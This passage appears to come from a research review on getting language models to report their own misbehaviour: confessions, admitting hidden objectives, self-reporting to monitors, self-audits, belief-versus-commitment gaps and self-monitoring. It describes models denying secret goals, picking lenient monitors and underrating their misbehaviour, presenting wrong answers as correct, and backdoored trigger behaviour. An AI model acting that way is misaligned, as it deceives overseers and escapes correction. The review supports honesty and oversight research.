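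A confession covers only what the developer asks about, while written reasoning can reveal a problem nobody thought to ask about. But recent models write down less of the reasoning that matters, and OpenAI found that confessions still worked when the model had answered without any written reasoning. Confessions may therefore become more useful as reasoning becomes harder to monitor, provided that the confessions remain truthful.

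### Admitting a goal that the model has orders to hide

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, gave a model a reason to lie when asked. They told GPT-4.1 to pursue a secret objective while doing an ordinary task, and to keep the objective strictly confidential. In one task, it had to book conference travel while choosing only American Airlines flights, even though they cost far more. In another, it had to organise a day trip while sharing the user's location with an outside email address.

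When Li and colleagues asked the model afterwards whether it had a hidden objective, it always denied having one. They then trained it on 770 short conversations, none of which mentioned hidden objectives. In half of them, the model answered a factual question wrongly and then admitted the answer was false when the user asked. In the other half, it answered correctly and confirmed the answer was true.

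After this training, GPT-4.1 admitted nearly all of its hidden objectives and rarely confessed to one it didn't have. Its F1 score, which accounts for both, rose from 0 to 0.98. Further questions brought out 28% to 100% of the details, depending on the task. In three of the four tasks, this share didn't fall when the researchers gave the model an innocent cover story to use if it let something slip.

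The experiment also shows how much a model's own context can help reveal its deception. The trained model confessed to nearly all of its hidden objectives, while a separate monitor built on GPT-4.1 detected almost none of them. Li and colleagues had chosen tasks on which such monitors do poorly, so the difference would probably be smaller on other tasks.

The model could always read the hidden objective in its instructions, so the result doesn't show that the method would reveal a goal that came from training, or that it would work on a model that resisted questioning for reasons of its own. The training also didn't make the model less likely to carry out the secret objective. The false answers seem to have been essential to the training, since an unpublished follow-up that trained only on the honest admissions reportedly had almost no effect, presumably because GPT-4.1 already admitted simple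 factual errors.

### Reporting without a direct question

Asking for a confession after every action takes computation, and by then the action may already have done harm. An agent that reported its own misbehaviour as it happened would be more useful. In *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) gave four open models tools to call an AI or human monitor, describe what they had done wrong and rate how serious it was. The test questions tempted the models to rely on a planted hint, to use what looked like a leaked answer, or to let a user's age or other personal attribute shape a recommendation. GPT-5 read each session and decided which cases the model should have reported.

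When using the monitoring tools was optional, the models reported only about 16% of the cases that deserved a report. When the instructions required at least one call to a monitoring tool, the number of reports rose to about 87% of the number of such cases. When the models' evaluation depended on making a call, it rose to 147%, so they were also reporting when nothing was wrong.

Golchin and Wetter concluded that the models never reported high-severity misbehaviour. This seems to refer to the models' own ratings, because across all the conditions the models reported 478 cases that GPT-5 rated as medium or high in severity. The models rated 474 of these as low, so a developer who didn't read the low-rated reports would have missed nearly all of them.

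In one version, the models could choose between an AI monitor and a junior, senior or lead human monitor, with tool descriptions that were otherwise identical. They mostly chose the AI or the junior human, and almost never the lead. Golchin and Wetter interpret this as the models looking for a lenient monitor. The low ratings could also explain the choice, since many organisations send minor problems to junior staff, but those ratings were misleading.

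None of the tests involved outright lying, and nobody had trained these models to report on themselves. Training may make a large difference. Golchin and Wetter cite a study by Lee, Yueh-Han and Korbak in which agents learned to call a tool when they were scheming, and this reduced undetected scheming more than comparable outside monitors did.

### Honesty that varies from one training run to the next

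If training doesn't directly reward honesty, whether a model admits failure may depend partly on chance. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) repeated the same training 20 times on a small, 1.5-billion-parameter model whose task was to combine four numbers to reach a target. The model already reported some of its failures before this training, which rewarded only correct solutions.

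The 20 resulting models solved similar shares of the problems, between 34% and 49%, but admitted anywhere from 26% to 90% of their failures. Even changing how the computer grouped its calculations, which altered only tiny rounding errors, could move the admission rate from 19% to 85%. Models that didn't admit a failure either ended without mentioning it or presented the wrong answer as correct.

A developer who tests one model's honesty therefore can't assume that the next will be equally honest, even if it is equally capable and trained the same way. Feng and colleagues found more stable results when training clearly specified the behaviour. They trained the model to start with a certain polite phrase whenever a marker appeared in the prompt, and in 19 of 20 runs it still followed the rule perfectly at the end. This suggests that rewarding honest reports directly, as OpenAI does, could make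 them more dependable, though Feng and colleagues didn't test confessions.

### Comparing models by their own audits

If honest reporting varies this much, a model that reports few problems may simply be judging itself leniently. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) found signs of this in 12 models. They gave each model three facts about a user and asked it to write something personal, such as a dating profile or a description of the user's home. In a later turn, the model marked the claims in its own text that had no good basis in the three facts. Claude Opus 4.7, which wasn't among the 12, judged the same texts independently.

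Models that found fewer unsupported claims in their own work tended to have more of them according to the outside judge. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.60. Qwen3-8B objected to only 13% of its own claims, the lowest share of any model, while the judge objected to 49%, the highest. But with only 12 models, the correlation is very uncertain (95% interval −0.90 to +0.06). It also weakens to −0.33 in the published figures when two of the smaller models, Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, are excluded.

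Six of the 12 models were clearly stricter than the judge in this format, although self-attribution bias might suggest that most would be too lenient. Kimi-K2.5 objected to 58% of its own claims, compared with the judge's 43%. The models seem to differ mainly in what they count as a reasonable inference.

A model's audit was more useful for comparing that model's own texts. The share of claims that a model flagged distinguished its worse texts from its better ones with an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.83, and above 0.75 for nine of the models. Developers can therefore use a self-audit to decide which of a model's outputs to examine first, but not which model to trust. The unsupported claims were mostly guesses that the models presented as facts, so the study is only indirect evidence about lies.

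### Firm claims that the model doubts

A developer can also ask questions that don't require the model to confess. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate, from 0 to 1, how likely each of their answers was to be true (*belief*) and how firmly they could defend it if challenged (*commitment*). The gap is commitment minus belief.

Some of the scenarios pressured models to mislead without telling them to say anything false. For the two models in the main comparison, Qwen3-32B and GLM-4.7-Flash, commitment was higher than belief on average only when an answer was deceptive. The gap for deceptive answers ranged from 0.03 to 0.31.

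The gap matters because readers see how firm an answer is but not the model's doubts about it. When people compared two deceptive answers to the same question, 78% of the time they said they would be more likely to follow the one with higher commitment. In scenarios where Asad and colleagues told Qwen to give a false answer, simply asking it to express the greatest possible certainty raised its commitment from 0.44 to 0.85, while its belief stayed below 0.1.

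Belief alone detected deception better than the gap did. Low belief identified deceptive answers with an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.88 when nobody had asked for a falsehood. Asad and colleagues also report an AUROC of 0.99, but that figure combines these answers with ones the models were told to falsify, so it may partly reflect differences between the prompts. GPT-5-Nano labeled the answers using the models' reasoning and the correct answers. If a model's reasoning concealed its intent to deceive, its answer might not have been labeled deceptive.

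These models reported low belief in their misleading claims, although a model that is misleading someone might be expected to claim high belief as well. They probably did so because neither their training nor their instructions gave them a reason to hide their doubts when asked. If developers started to penalise models for reporting low belief, this sign of deception might disappear.

The model did not need the context in which it wrote the answers to rate the deceptive ones lower. When Asad and colleagues showed the answers to the same model in a fresh context, it still gave the deceptive ones an average belief of 0.16 to 0.56, compared with 0.77 to 0.81 for the others. This supports the optimists' claim that a copy of a model can recognise a statement the original knew to be false, at least when the model already knows the truth or can judge it from the question.

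The method failed on some models that researchers had trained to answer yes-or-no questions wrongly whenever a message contained an irrelevant trigger. One version of Qwen gave wrong answers when it saw a female name, and its average belief in them was 0.87. The method's AUROC on this model was close to 0.5, or about chance level. The training may have changed what the model treated as true. If so, the model had no doubts to report and wasn't deceiving anyone by the definition used here.

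### Checking the reasoning before the answer

*Mitigating Deceptive Alignment via Self-Monitoring* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that writes its reasoning, then assesses whether that reasoning is deceptive or unsafe before writing its answer.

To teach the model to do this, the researchers collected examples of reasoning and had another model write an assessment of each one. People corrected the assessments, and the researchers added an answer without deceptive or harmful intent. The trained model deceived 43.8% less often, on average, than models that reasoned without the check. This figure doesn't measure how many deceptive plans the model noticed. Some of the reduction may also come from training on honest answers, in which case that part would have occurred without the self-monitoring.

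Ji and colleagues also used the model's assessments as a reward in reinforcement learning, reducing the reward whenever the model flagged its own reasoning as deceptive. This encourages honest reasoning, but the model could avoid the penalty just as well by no longer flagging its deceptions. OpenAI's method avoids that problem by rewarding the model for an admission. Even so, Ji and colleagues found that their model disguised its reasoning less than one whose reward came from a weak outside judge.
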